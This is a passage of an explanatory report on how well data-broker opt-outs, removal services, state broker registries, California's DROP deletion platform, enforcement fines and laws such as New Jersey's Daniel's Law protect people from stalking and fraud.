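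Only 22 brokers supplied any data, and most of those that replied said they had none. The researcher had already given all of them personal details as proof of identity. Forty-five brokers asked for information the law classes as sensitive, such as a signature, a selfie or an identity document, and seven asked for a full Social Security number. The researcher was able to submit requests to six of those seven, and only two of the six replied.

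In a 2026 study, two students sent data brokers 322 deletion requests in the name of one invented person and 358 opt-out requests in the name of another. Only 97 brokers (30%) reported the result of the deletion request. Of the brokers asked to opt someone out, 22% demanded proof of identity, which the law forbids.

Brokers that didn't reply didn't necessarily ignore the request. Some may treat the "thank you" page after a form as their answer, and some may have recognised the names as fake. The invented people had no records to delete, so the study measured brokers' replies rather than removals. About eight brokers said they had deleted data that could not have existed, which suggests that a confirmation isn't reliable evidence of deletion.

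A few responses were worse than no response. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people. Another confirmed a deletion and attached a sample of its records that included information about real people.

Gueorguieva and colleagues found similar obstacles when they examined the request pages of 250 registered brokers. They estimated that 43% of all registered brokers gave people no way to use at least one of their legal rights, and that 37% demanded identity checks where the law bars them. One opt-out form required the user to solve eight consecutive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots.

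Yet brokers that publish figures say they fulfil more than 80% of deletion and opt-out requests. This may be partly because 45% of brokers published no figures, and those are probably not the most diligent. Brokers also differ in what they count as fulfilling a request.

Findem, a recruitment-data company on California's registry, received 418,096 privacy requests in 2025, according to a May supplement to the Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), by Democratic staff in the US Congress. It granted 81,481 at least in part and said it had no data on the person in 336,611 cases, or about 80%. The staff had earlier worried that a similar share for 2024 meant Findem was failing to act on requests, but if Findem's explanation is right, it had nothing to remove in most cases.

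Findem said it gets about 35,000 requests a month from privacy companies acting for customers, which would account for almost all of the total. These companies apparently send many requests without knowing whether the broker holds any data on the customer. That may be sensible, since asking first takes another request, but it means the number of requests a service sends is a poor measure of how much data it has removed.

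### Deletion pages that search engines could not show

People who file their own opt-out requests have to find the right page. The Markup's *We caught companies making it harder to delete your personal data online* (August 2025) reported that 35 of California's 499 registered brokers had added code to their deletion or opt-out pages that blocked search engines from listing the pages. Most of the companies that replied said they hadn't known about the code, but two said they had added it to avoid spam. Telesign, which sells fraud-prevention services, also had no link to its form on its homepage. The link was about 7,000 words into its privacy policy.

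Senator Maggie Hassan then wrote to five of the brokers. Comscore, Telesign, 6sense and IQVIA Digital removed the code that hid their pages, according to the Joint Economic Committee Minority report of February 2026. Findem did so after the report criticised it by name, and said it had overlooked the senator's letter. Publicity and the senator's letters fixed most of the problem within a year. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) found that by May only eight of the original 35 brokers were still hiding their pages.

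It is much less clear how many more people got their data removed as a result. Findem's opt-out page had 679 visitors in about three years, and it was missing from search results for nearly all of that time. The privacy companies that sent hundreds of thousands of requests evidently had no trouble reaching Findem. Of the five companies, only 6sense said it paid outside auditors to check both how visible its opt-out page was and how often requests succeeded. The report's widely quoted figure of $20.9 billion is an estimate of losses from identity theft after four data breaches and does not measure the effect of hidden opt-out pages.

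### Ten copies of one address

Suppose an address appears in ten places and each removal succeeds 70% of the time, the rate for manual requests in the Consumer Reports test. If the results are independent, the chance of removing all ten copies is 0.7^10, or about 3%. On average, three copies would remain. Even with a 95% success rate, the chance that at least one copy remained would be 40%.

How much this matters depends on how many places someone checks.

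| Places checked | Chance of finding no copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |

Opting out of most sites that list their data may protect someone fairly well against a casual searcher but do little against an AI agent. If ten sites listed the data and most have removed it, an angry stranger who opens one search result and gives up will usually find nothing. An agent can keep going and check all ten for little extra money, so it will almost always find a remaining copy.

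Real removals are not independent, though, because some sites get their listings from others, so one request can remove several copies. EasyOptOuts told customers that its requests to 134 brokers led to removals from 42 more. If all ten copies came from one source and disappeared or survived together, the chance of removing every copy would be 70% rather than 3%.

Sites also differ in how readily they comply. In the Consumer Reports test, the services removed 66% of the listings on PeopleFinders but only 16% of those on CheckPeople. If seven of the ten places always honour a request and three never do, the average success rate is still 70%, but the chance of removing every copy is zero. With a 70% average, that chance can be anywhere from zero to 70%. A removal service that advertises only its average success rate therefore leaves out the chance of removing every copy, which is what a person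 in hiding most needs to know.

Incomplete customer details can also cause the same failure on many sites. A service that has only a customer's old surname may miss her new address on every site that lists it under her new surname. Sending the same request again next month won't help, because the service still won't have the new surname.

Partial removal may still make it harder for an agent to identify a person's current address. People-search sites mix current addresses with old ones, and an agent that finds ten listings can compare them to work out which address is current. If only two listings remain and they give different addresses, the agent may choose the wrong one.

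No study appears to have tested the same agent on the same people before and after they opted out, so the claim that removal services can't stop an agent is based mainly on arithmetic and on agents' performance in other experiments.

### Whether it is worth the trouble

The case for opting out is strongest for someone who may face hostile strangers but isn't yet a target. *Doxxing Safety Pt I* (Barnett, 2026), a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, advises people to reduce the information available about them and to learn the steps well ahead of time. Acting early matters because an opt-out can't remove an address that somebody has already copied to a forum. But it can remove the results that are easiest to find, and an angry person may lose interest if the search takes an hour instead of a minute.

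Delay protects much less against someone patient. It also protects less against software, which can keep going after a person would have lost interest. One volunteer's decoys barely slowed the software down.

Filing requests by hand is free but slow. The two students in the 2026 Irvine study spent about 25 hours on deletion requests and 20 hours on opt-outs, and van Kempen and colleagues expect most people to need longer than computer science students in their twenties. Someone mainly worried about a stalker could save most of that time by starting with the people-search sites, since few stalkers will buy a marketing list. But anyone filing requests may have to repeat them whenever a listing returns.

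Paying a removal service saves time. Consumer Reports, which runs its own request service, concluded in *Reflections on Two Years of Operating an Authorized Agent Service* that some requests take persistence and extra identity checks to get through, and that removal services can still be useful. The companies it tested charge from $19.99 to several thousand dollars a year.

Customers also have to give removal services more personal data. All ten services that He and colleagues compared require a full name, an email address and at least a city, and several require a street address, phone number and date of birth. Consumer Reports found that the privacy policies of DeleteMe, Optery and the owner of IDX allowed the companies to transfer customers' data if the business changed ownership. IDX was also verifying email addresses over an unencrypted connection at the time. The chief executive of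 Onerep, another removal service, had ties to several people-search sites.

If a woman has moved to escape a former partner, her new address is the fact she most needs to keep out of other companies' files, but a removal service is more likely to find listings of it if she supplies it. Giving only her old address is safer if the service later has a breach, but the service may then miss listings of the new one.

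None of these removal studies measured whether customers suffered less stalking, harassment or fraud. The closest evidence is from telemarketing. In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) filled in forms on 105 health-insurance quote websites as invented customers, each with a working phone number and email address. They randomly divided these invented customers into three groups. One group opted out by phone and joined the national Do Not Call list, another opted out by email, and the third did nothing.

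Over the next 60 days, both kinds of opt-out significantly reduced the number of calls, texts and emails. Opting out by phone worked fastest, but neither method stopped the contact completely, and marketers often resumed from new numbers. The trial is good evidence that opting out can reduce unwanted marketing, but much weaker evidence that it can reduce stalking. A telemarketer risks a fine for ignoring an opt-out request, while a stalker never receives the request and needs only one listing that the broker missed.

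A similar trial for stalking would need about 113,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, assuming that 1.3% of people were stalked in a year, as in 2019, and that removing their listings prevented one case in ten. Researchers could use far fewer people by recruiting those already in danger, but they would then have to leave half of those people's listings up.

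## What registries, deletion platforms and sale bans have achieved

People can't ask a data broker to delete their data unless they know the broker exists. In 2018 Vermont passed the first US law requiring brokers to register publicly, and California, Texas and Oregon later set up their own registries. New Jersey and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2026.

| Registry | Who must register | What brokers disclose | Penalty for not registering |
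|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont, since 2019 | Businesses that sell data on people they have no direct relationship with | Opt-out methods, checks on buyers, breaches, data on minors | $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year, before a 2026 law raised it |
| California, since 2020 | Much the same | Sensitive data collected, kinds of recipient, numbers of privacy requests | $200 a day, no cap |
| Texas, since 2024 | Firms that earn over half their revenue from such data, or any revenue from data on more than 50,000 people | Types of data, checks on buyers, breaches | $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year |
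| Oregon, since 2024 | Much the same as Vermont's original law | Contact details and opt-out methods | Up to $500 a day and $10,000 a year |
| New Jersey, from 2027 | Brokers, and companies that sell their own customers' data to brokers | Opt-out and deletion methods, checks on buyers, breaches, data on minors | $2,500 a day, no cap |

New Jersey's law is the broadest and the most expensive for brokers. Annual fees run from $5,000 to $1.5 million, depending on how many residents' data a company sells, according to Brandmeyer's *Data Brokers & Beyond*. The legislature introduced and passed the bill within two days, and the law may not remain in its present form. A senior official said the administration would not enforce it until legislators fixed "certain defects", according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026). The state expects the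 first registrations between April and June 2027, according to National Law Review's *Update on New Jersey's New Data Broker Rule* (2026).

Vermont's new law widens its definition of a data broker and gives residents the right to have their data deleted, according to Szewczyk's *Vermont Just Changed the Rules for Data Brokers*. Connecticut will require brokers to register from January 2027 and plans a one-stop deletion system by July 2028, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut's Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

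A registry alone does not remove any data, since a broker can register, pay the fee and keep selling the same data to the same customers. So far, registries have mainly helped people who study or police the industry. The Irvine researchers used California's list to test brokers' replies, and the Markup reporters used it to find hidden deletion pages.

The registration questions about whether brokers check their buyers are the most relevant to stalking and fraud, but a broker can answer that it makes no checks and stay in business. Vermont's 2018 law also forbids anyone to acquire brokered data to stalk, harass or defraud someone. This gives the state another ground for legal action afterwards, but it doesn't require the seller to ask why the buyer wants the data.

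Many brokers may not have registered. In June 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compared the four state lists and found hundreds of companies that had registered in one state but not in another, with 524 missing from Texas's list and 291 from California's. Some probably did not have to register in every state, since states define data brokers differently and a firm may hold no data on a particular state's residents. In three of the four states, the maximum penalty for failing to register for a whole year was $10,000.

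### How DROP works

California's Delete Act of 2023 added a deletion system, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), to the registry. DROP opened to the public on 1 January 2026 and lets a person send a single deletion request to every registered broker.

Suppose that Marisol Vance, the fictional woman introduced earlier, lives in California. To use DROP, she first proves her residence through a separate state system, and DROP stores only the result. She then enters her name, phone number, email address and other details. She can also add her phone's advertising ID, which location brokers use, or her car's identification number.

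DROP puts each detail through a hash function, which turns text into a random-looking string of characters and always produces the same string from the same text. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download the hashed requests at least once every 45 days, hash their own records in the same way and look for identical strings, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

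| What the broker finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| One person who matches | Delete everything it holds on that person, except exempt data |
| Several people who match | Stop selling or sharing data on all of them, though it may keep the data |
| Nobody who matches | Keep the request and check new records against it before selling them |

The second rule would apply if a broker had attached the same phone number to Marisol and her mother. The broker would have to stop selling both women's data, so its uncertainty would benefit them. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* sets out the third rule, which deals with the old problem of listings that come back when a broker buys a new batch of records.

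The broker then has 45 days to report what it did. It may already have waited up to 45 days to download the request, so Marisol might not see a result for 90 days.

Hashing makes matching stricter than it is when brokers build their own files. A broker that joins "Jane Doe" and "Jane Dae" when it builds a file can't do so with hashed names, because the two produce completely different strings. But if one identifier does match, the broker has to delete the whole file, including any misspelled parts. Extra details therefore improve the chances of deletion, and CalPrivacy encourages people to fill in any fields they left blank.

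Hashing also may not hide the phone numbers on the deletion list. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a broker could in principle hash them all and see which ones match. It would learn little about people it already had on file, but it could discover numbers it had never held.

A broker that fails to process requests on time faces a fine of $200 per request per day, according to Hey SoCal's *One request to delete your data from every registered data broker*. A broker that missed the deadline for 550,000 requests by one day could therefore be fined $110 million. California is unlikely to collect that much from a small broker, but the possibility gives the agency considerable leverage.

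### The first results

More than 550,000 Californians, about 1.4% of the population, had signed up for DROP by the beginning of October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). The platform covered more than 650 brokers by then, up from the 581 that Clarip's *California's DROP Platform Reaches 300,000 Users* gives for June. Fines against other firms may have prompted some of the additional brokers to register.

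CalPrivacy reported that at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of users, and that 100 or more brokers had done so for 70%. If those shares apply to everyone who had signed up, brokers carried out at least 38.5 million deletions. Brokers had been processing requests for just over two months, though the agency calls the period "the first three months". Submitting a request through the agency's platform takes less than ten minutes, whereas the Irvine students needed about 25 hours to send 322 requests one at a time.

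That saves a great deal of effort, and no removal service in the published tests came close to it. But the figures come from brokers' own reports, and independent audits do not start until January 2028, according to DataGrail's *The Delete Act and DROP*. A hundred brokers is also only about 15% of the list. The others may have held nothing on the user, held only exempt data, failed to find a match or not yet reported. According to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)*, every broker should have finished its first cycle by November, so the October figures date from when the system was still starting up.

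More importantly, the total doesn't show which brokers deleted which data. If a hundred advertising companies have deleted Marisol's file but the largest people-search sites still show her address, she has probably gained little protection from a stalker.

### Enforcement

By mid-August 2026, CalPrivacy had penalised 14 brokers for failing to register, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins* (2026). On 1 September it also fined SalesIntel, a Virginia company, $36,400. SalesIntel offers more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile numbers, and one of its products identifies people who visit a client's website and supplies their contact details, according to CalPrivacy's announcement of the decision (2026).

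| Company | Announced in 2026 | Fine for not registering | Days that the fine would cover at $200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamasters | January | $45,000 | 225 |
| S&P Global | January | $62,600 | 313 |
| Cybba | August | $52,400 | 262 |
| SalesIntel | September | $36,400 | 182 |

Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown* (2026) reports the two January fines, and CalPrivacy (2026) reports the fine against Cybba, which sells location data and inferences to advertisers. Fining firms at a flat daily rate burdens small firms much more than large ones. S&P Global's annual revenue is more than $14 billion, so it takes in the amount of its $62,600 fine in under three minutes.

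The other terms of these orders matter more than the money to the people whose data the brokers held. SalesIntel must now process deletion requests through DROP. Datamasters, which sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, had to delete all the data it held on Californians, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency takes action against two data brokers* (2026). That order removed every Californian from a list that a fraudster might well have wanted, including people who had never heard of DROP.

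CalPrivacy fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, $116,490, the largest broker fine of the summer. The company had registered late and required Californians to supply part of their Social Security number to opt out, according to CalPrivacy (2026). This was the agency's first case against a broker under both the Delete Act and the state's general privacy law.

A CalPrivacy advisory of 3 September dealt with brokers that register but give wrong answers. A broker can owe $200 for each day an incorrect entry stays on the registry, and the agency warned that it treats honest mistakes the same as deliberate ones. An error entered at the 31 January deadline would have cost $43,000 by the day of the advisory. The seven brokers that told EPIC they had wrongly declared foreign sales were therefore admitting to errors the state could fine them for. Daily fines give brokers a reason to correct errors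 quickly, but they also discourage brokers from disclosing those errors to reporters.

All of these cases concern late or false registration, or an obstructive opt-out procedure. They show that California is willing to pursue brokers in other states, and several of the companies now process DROP requests as a result. None involved checking whether a registered broker had carried out the deletions it reported.

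### What deletion leaves behind

The biggest gap for anyone worried about their home address is the exemption for public records. California's privacy law does not treat information from government records as personal information, so a broker may keep an address it copied from a property deed or a court filing. DROP can show "Record deleted" while the address is still on the broker's website, because the label means only that the broker has deleted whatever was not exempt.

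People-search listings usually combine information from several kinds of source. If Marisol bought her new house, the address could come from the deed, which is a public record, and stay listed. Her mobile number came from a warranty card, so the broker should delete it. The broker probably inferred the list of her associates. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that inferences about a person count as personal information even if a business draws them from public records, so the broker should delete that list too.

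Renters may be better protected than homeowners under this rule, because no deed links their names to their addresses. Nearly half of California's households rent. Still, an eviction case, a business licence or a traffic court record can contain a renter's address.

Nobody has published the share of people-search listings that remain after a DROP request. The public-records exemption lets sites keep an address but doesn't require them to, and many sites remove whole listings when people ask. In the Consumer Reports test, manual requests removed 70% of listings, even though much of their content came from public records. DROP may therefore remove more than the law requires. But a site has a stronger commercial reason to use the exemption when it receives half a million requests at once than when it receives a few at a time.

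Data already covered by federal laws on credit reporting, banking and medical privacy is also largely exempt. This can include the name, address and Social Security number at the top of a credit file, which investigators use to trace people. Docusearch got Amy Boyer's Social Security number from such a file.

DROP also doesn't cover companies that sell data about their own customers. Governor Newsom signed a law on 27 September, SB 923, that expands what these companies must delete when a customer asks them directly. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that from January 2027 they must also delete data they obtained from third parties, such as brokers. The law also lets businesses keep suppression lists. Customers still have to write to each company separately, as they did to brokers before DROP.

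A deletion request also cannot recall data that a broker has already sold. If the buyer is another registered broker, it will receive the same request through DROP. But a fraudster who bought a list in July still has it, and no regulator can erase the criminal data collections that the imageboard's doxxing tools use.

Finally, only Californians can use DROP, while people-search listings connect relatives across the country. Even if Marisol's listing disappeared, the listing for her brother in Nevada could still name her as a relative and give one of her old addresses.

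### Bans on selling sensitive data

Maryland, Oregon, Virginia, Connecticut and New Jersey have banned the sale of some or all kinds of sensitive data, according to EPIC (2026). A ban protects even people who have never heard of brokers, whereas a deletion law leaves data on sale until someone objects. New Jersey's ban applies to sellers of any size, and a broker there could owe $50,000 for each record it sells if the state enforces the law.

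These bans mainly cover data such as precise location, health and religion. They do not usually cover home addresses, so people-search sites can go on selling them. The bans are better suited to stopping sales of lists of people with dementia, or of phone-tracking files that show where someone sleeps. None of the five states appears to have published figures on how many such sales have stopped.

### Daniel's Law

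New Jersey restricts the publication of home addresses, but only for certain officials and their families. The state passed Daniel's Law in 2020 after the attack on Judge Esther Salas's family. Judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families can tell a business to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. The business then has ten business days to comply, and owes at least $1,000 for each violation if it doesn't.

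Officials can also assign their claims, and more than 19,000 have assigned theirs to Atlas Data Privacy, whose online service sends the notices. Atlas has filed over 150 lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *Daniel's Law Lawsuits Constitutionality Update*. A defendant that ignored notices from all 19,000 people would owe at least $19 million. The defendants include Zillow, Thomson Reuters and publishers of voter records, as well as people-search sites.

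They argue that the law violates the First Amendment. The federal trial judge let the cases continue in 2024, partly by reading the law as punishing only negligent businesses. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that reading in August 2026, holding in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that a business that misses the deadline is liable even if it was not at fault. The legislature had deleted "reasonable person" wording from the law in 2022, and the court declined to put it back.

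The court left the constitutional question to the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. First Amendment experts expect the law to be struck down because of the ruling, according to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reported, though, that in September the Third Circuit refused to pause evidence-gathering in the lawsuits while it considers the challenge. The appeal was still pending in late October.

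The Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's version on 27 October, according to *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026). The trial court had accepted that protecting judges and police officers was a compelling aim, but found the law too broad because it let officials sue a broker without first asking it to remove anything, even if the broker didn't know it was doing something wrong (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). New Jersey's law requires officials to ask for removal first, but it also lacks a requirement that the broker knew it was doing wrong. The Fourth Circuit's decision doesn't bind the Third Circuit, so the two courts could reach different results.

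### Free speech and the brokers' objections

Much of the legal dispute is about how strictly courts should examine these laws. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that a restriction on speech serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary, and few laws pass. The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that courts should apply this test to Daniel's Law because it singles out speech by its content. The New Jersey Attorney General's office (2025) replied in its brief that privacy in the home has long coexisted with free speech, and that the law mostly affects commercial speech, which courts protect less strongly.

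That reply fits a site that sells addresses for a few dollars better than it fits a newspaper. Charlie Kratovil, a local editor in New Jersey, used public records to show that the official in charge of New Brunswick's police lived in Cape May, about two hours away. The official invoked Daniel's Law to stop him from publishing the street address. In 2025 the state's highest court ruled against Kratovil because he could still report the town. He lost little, but in another case the exact address might be essential to the story, for instance if a contractor had given an official the house.

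Political groups have a similar complaint, since they use home addresses to contact voters and donors. In April 2026 a federal court upheld Daniel's Law in a case involving a company that raises funds for Democrats, even though the law regulates political speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

Companies also say that nobody can process thousands of notices in ten business days. This is harder to believe given that California expects brokers to process more than half a million DROP requests in each 45-day cycle. The comparison is imperfect because DROP delivers requests in one standard file, while Atlas's customers send individual emails. New Jersey could probably address much of the companies' objection by copying California's format, and it could excuse a company that misses the deadline because of a flood or power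 failure.

Another objection is that the law protects too few people. A police officer in New Jersey can demand $1,000 from a site that keeps his address online, while a woman hiding from a former husband generally can't. Extending the right to everyone would help her, but it would also strengthen the free-speech case against the law by making far more information illegal to publish.

### Keeping an address out of the records

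Address-confidentiality programmes give survivors of domestic violence, stalking and similar crimes a substitute address and forward their mail. State and local agencies must accept the substitute in place of the real address. Washington State started the first programme in 1991, and most states now have one.

A survivor who joins the programme before she moves can keep her new address out of many of the public records that DROP exempts. A deletion request can then cover what brokers collect from commercial sources, so the two work better together. But the programme can't remove an address that is already in circulation, and private companies often don't have to accept the substitute address. Even one delivery account in her real name could reveal where she lives.

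These programmes could help some of the survivors whom EPIC describes as afraid to rent a home or go to court. Little published research examines whether participants are attacked less often, and a fair comparison would be difficult because people join when they are already in danger.

### Federal and European rules

In December 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring many data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act allows companies to sell credit reports only for certain purposes, such as a loan, a job application or a tenancy. The proposal would have applied the same limit to many sales of the names, addresses and Social Security numbers at the top of credit files, so curiosity about a stranger would no longer have been a lawful reason for such a sale. It would probably have done much less about addresses that brokers copy from property deeds. The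 bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

Since June 2024, the main federal law aimed at brokers has barred them from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to organisations those countries control. Sensitive data includes precise location, health and membership of the armed forces. A broker could no longer lawfully sell the Duke team's military lists to a Chinese company. But the team posed as a buyer in Singapore, which is not one of the four countries, so a broker could make the same sale today unless it knew that someone in one of those countries was behind it. The law also doesn't stop brokers from selling data to an American who has a grudge against someone.

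In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal ground before it uses personal data, even if the data is already public. A company that gets someone's data from a third party must normally inform that person within a month. People can demand that a company erase their data, and can always stop it from using the data for direct marketing. A site that sold the address and relatives of every adult would have great trouble meeting these conditions, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

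Yet Sweden has such sites, which list the addresses and birthdays of most adults. They hold publishing certificates that bring them under the country's constitutional protection for the press. European rules also have less force against companies outside Europe. Baudoux, the Belgian reporter, got his phone-tracking file from an American broker. When the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 over its collection of faces, the company replied that European law did not apply to it.

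### Deletions and harm

There is good evidence that laws can make brokers register, and reasonable evidence that DROP makes them delete data on a large scale. There is almost no evidence that either has prevented stalking or fraud. CalPrivacy tells users that deletion can reduce spam and the risk of identity theft, which is plausible, but it hasn't reported a measured fall in either.

At least two of the police and corrections officers who sued under Daniel's Law allege that people who stalked or threatened them had found their addresses on brokers' websites, according to the New Jersey court's opinion. If a court confirms these allegations, they would be some of the clearest known evidence linking a broker's listing to a threat at someone's home, but they wouldn't show how many such threats the law has stopped.

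Federal judges have had a similar right to removal since December 2022. In 2025 strangers sent pizzas, some ordered in Daniel Anderl's name, to many judges' homes, apparently to show they knew where the judges lived. The senders could have found the addresses on a site that ignored the law, in a property record or in an old copy of the data, and some of the judges may never have asked for removal. Still, the episode suggests that a right to removal, even for a small and well-protected group, doesn't make addresses hard to find.

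DROP has enough users for a proper study. The trial of opt-outs and stalking would have needed about 113,000 people in each group, and more than four times that many have signed up. But comparing users with other Californians could mislead. People who fear a stalker have more reason to join, so users might report more stalking even if DROP was protecting them. The state could avoid this by inviting randomly chosen households and comparing those households with the rest, though it would need a far larger sample if few of those invited signed up.

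A test with an AI agent would be quicker. Researchers could have an agent profile a few hundred consenting Californians before they used DROP and again after the brokers had reported back, and compare them with a group who signed up later. Given the exemptions, the agent would probably still find most homeowners' addresses but fewer mobile numbers. A fraudster who buys lists of people by age, debt or illness might lose much more, because brokers infer or buy most of that information and the public-records exemption doesn't cover it.
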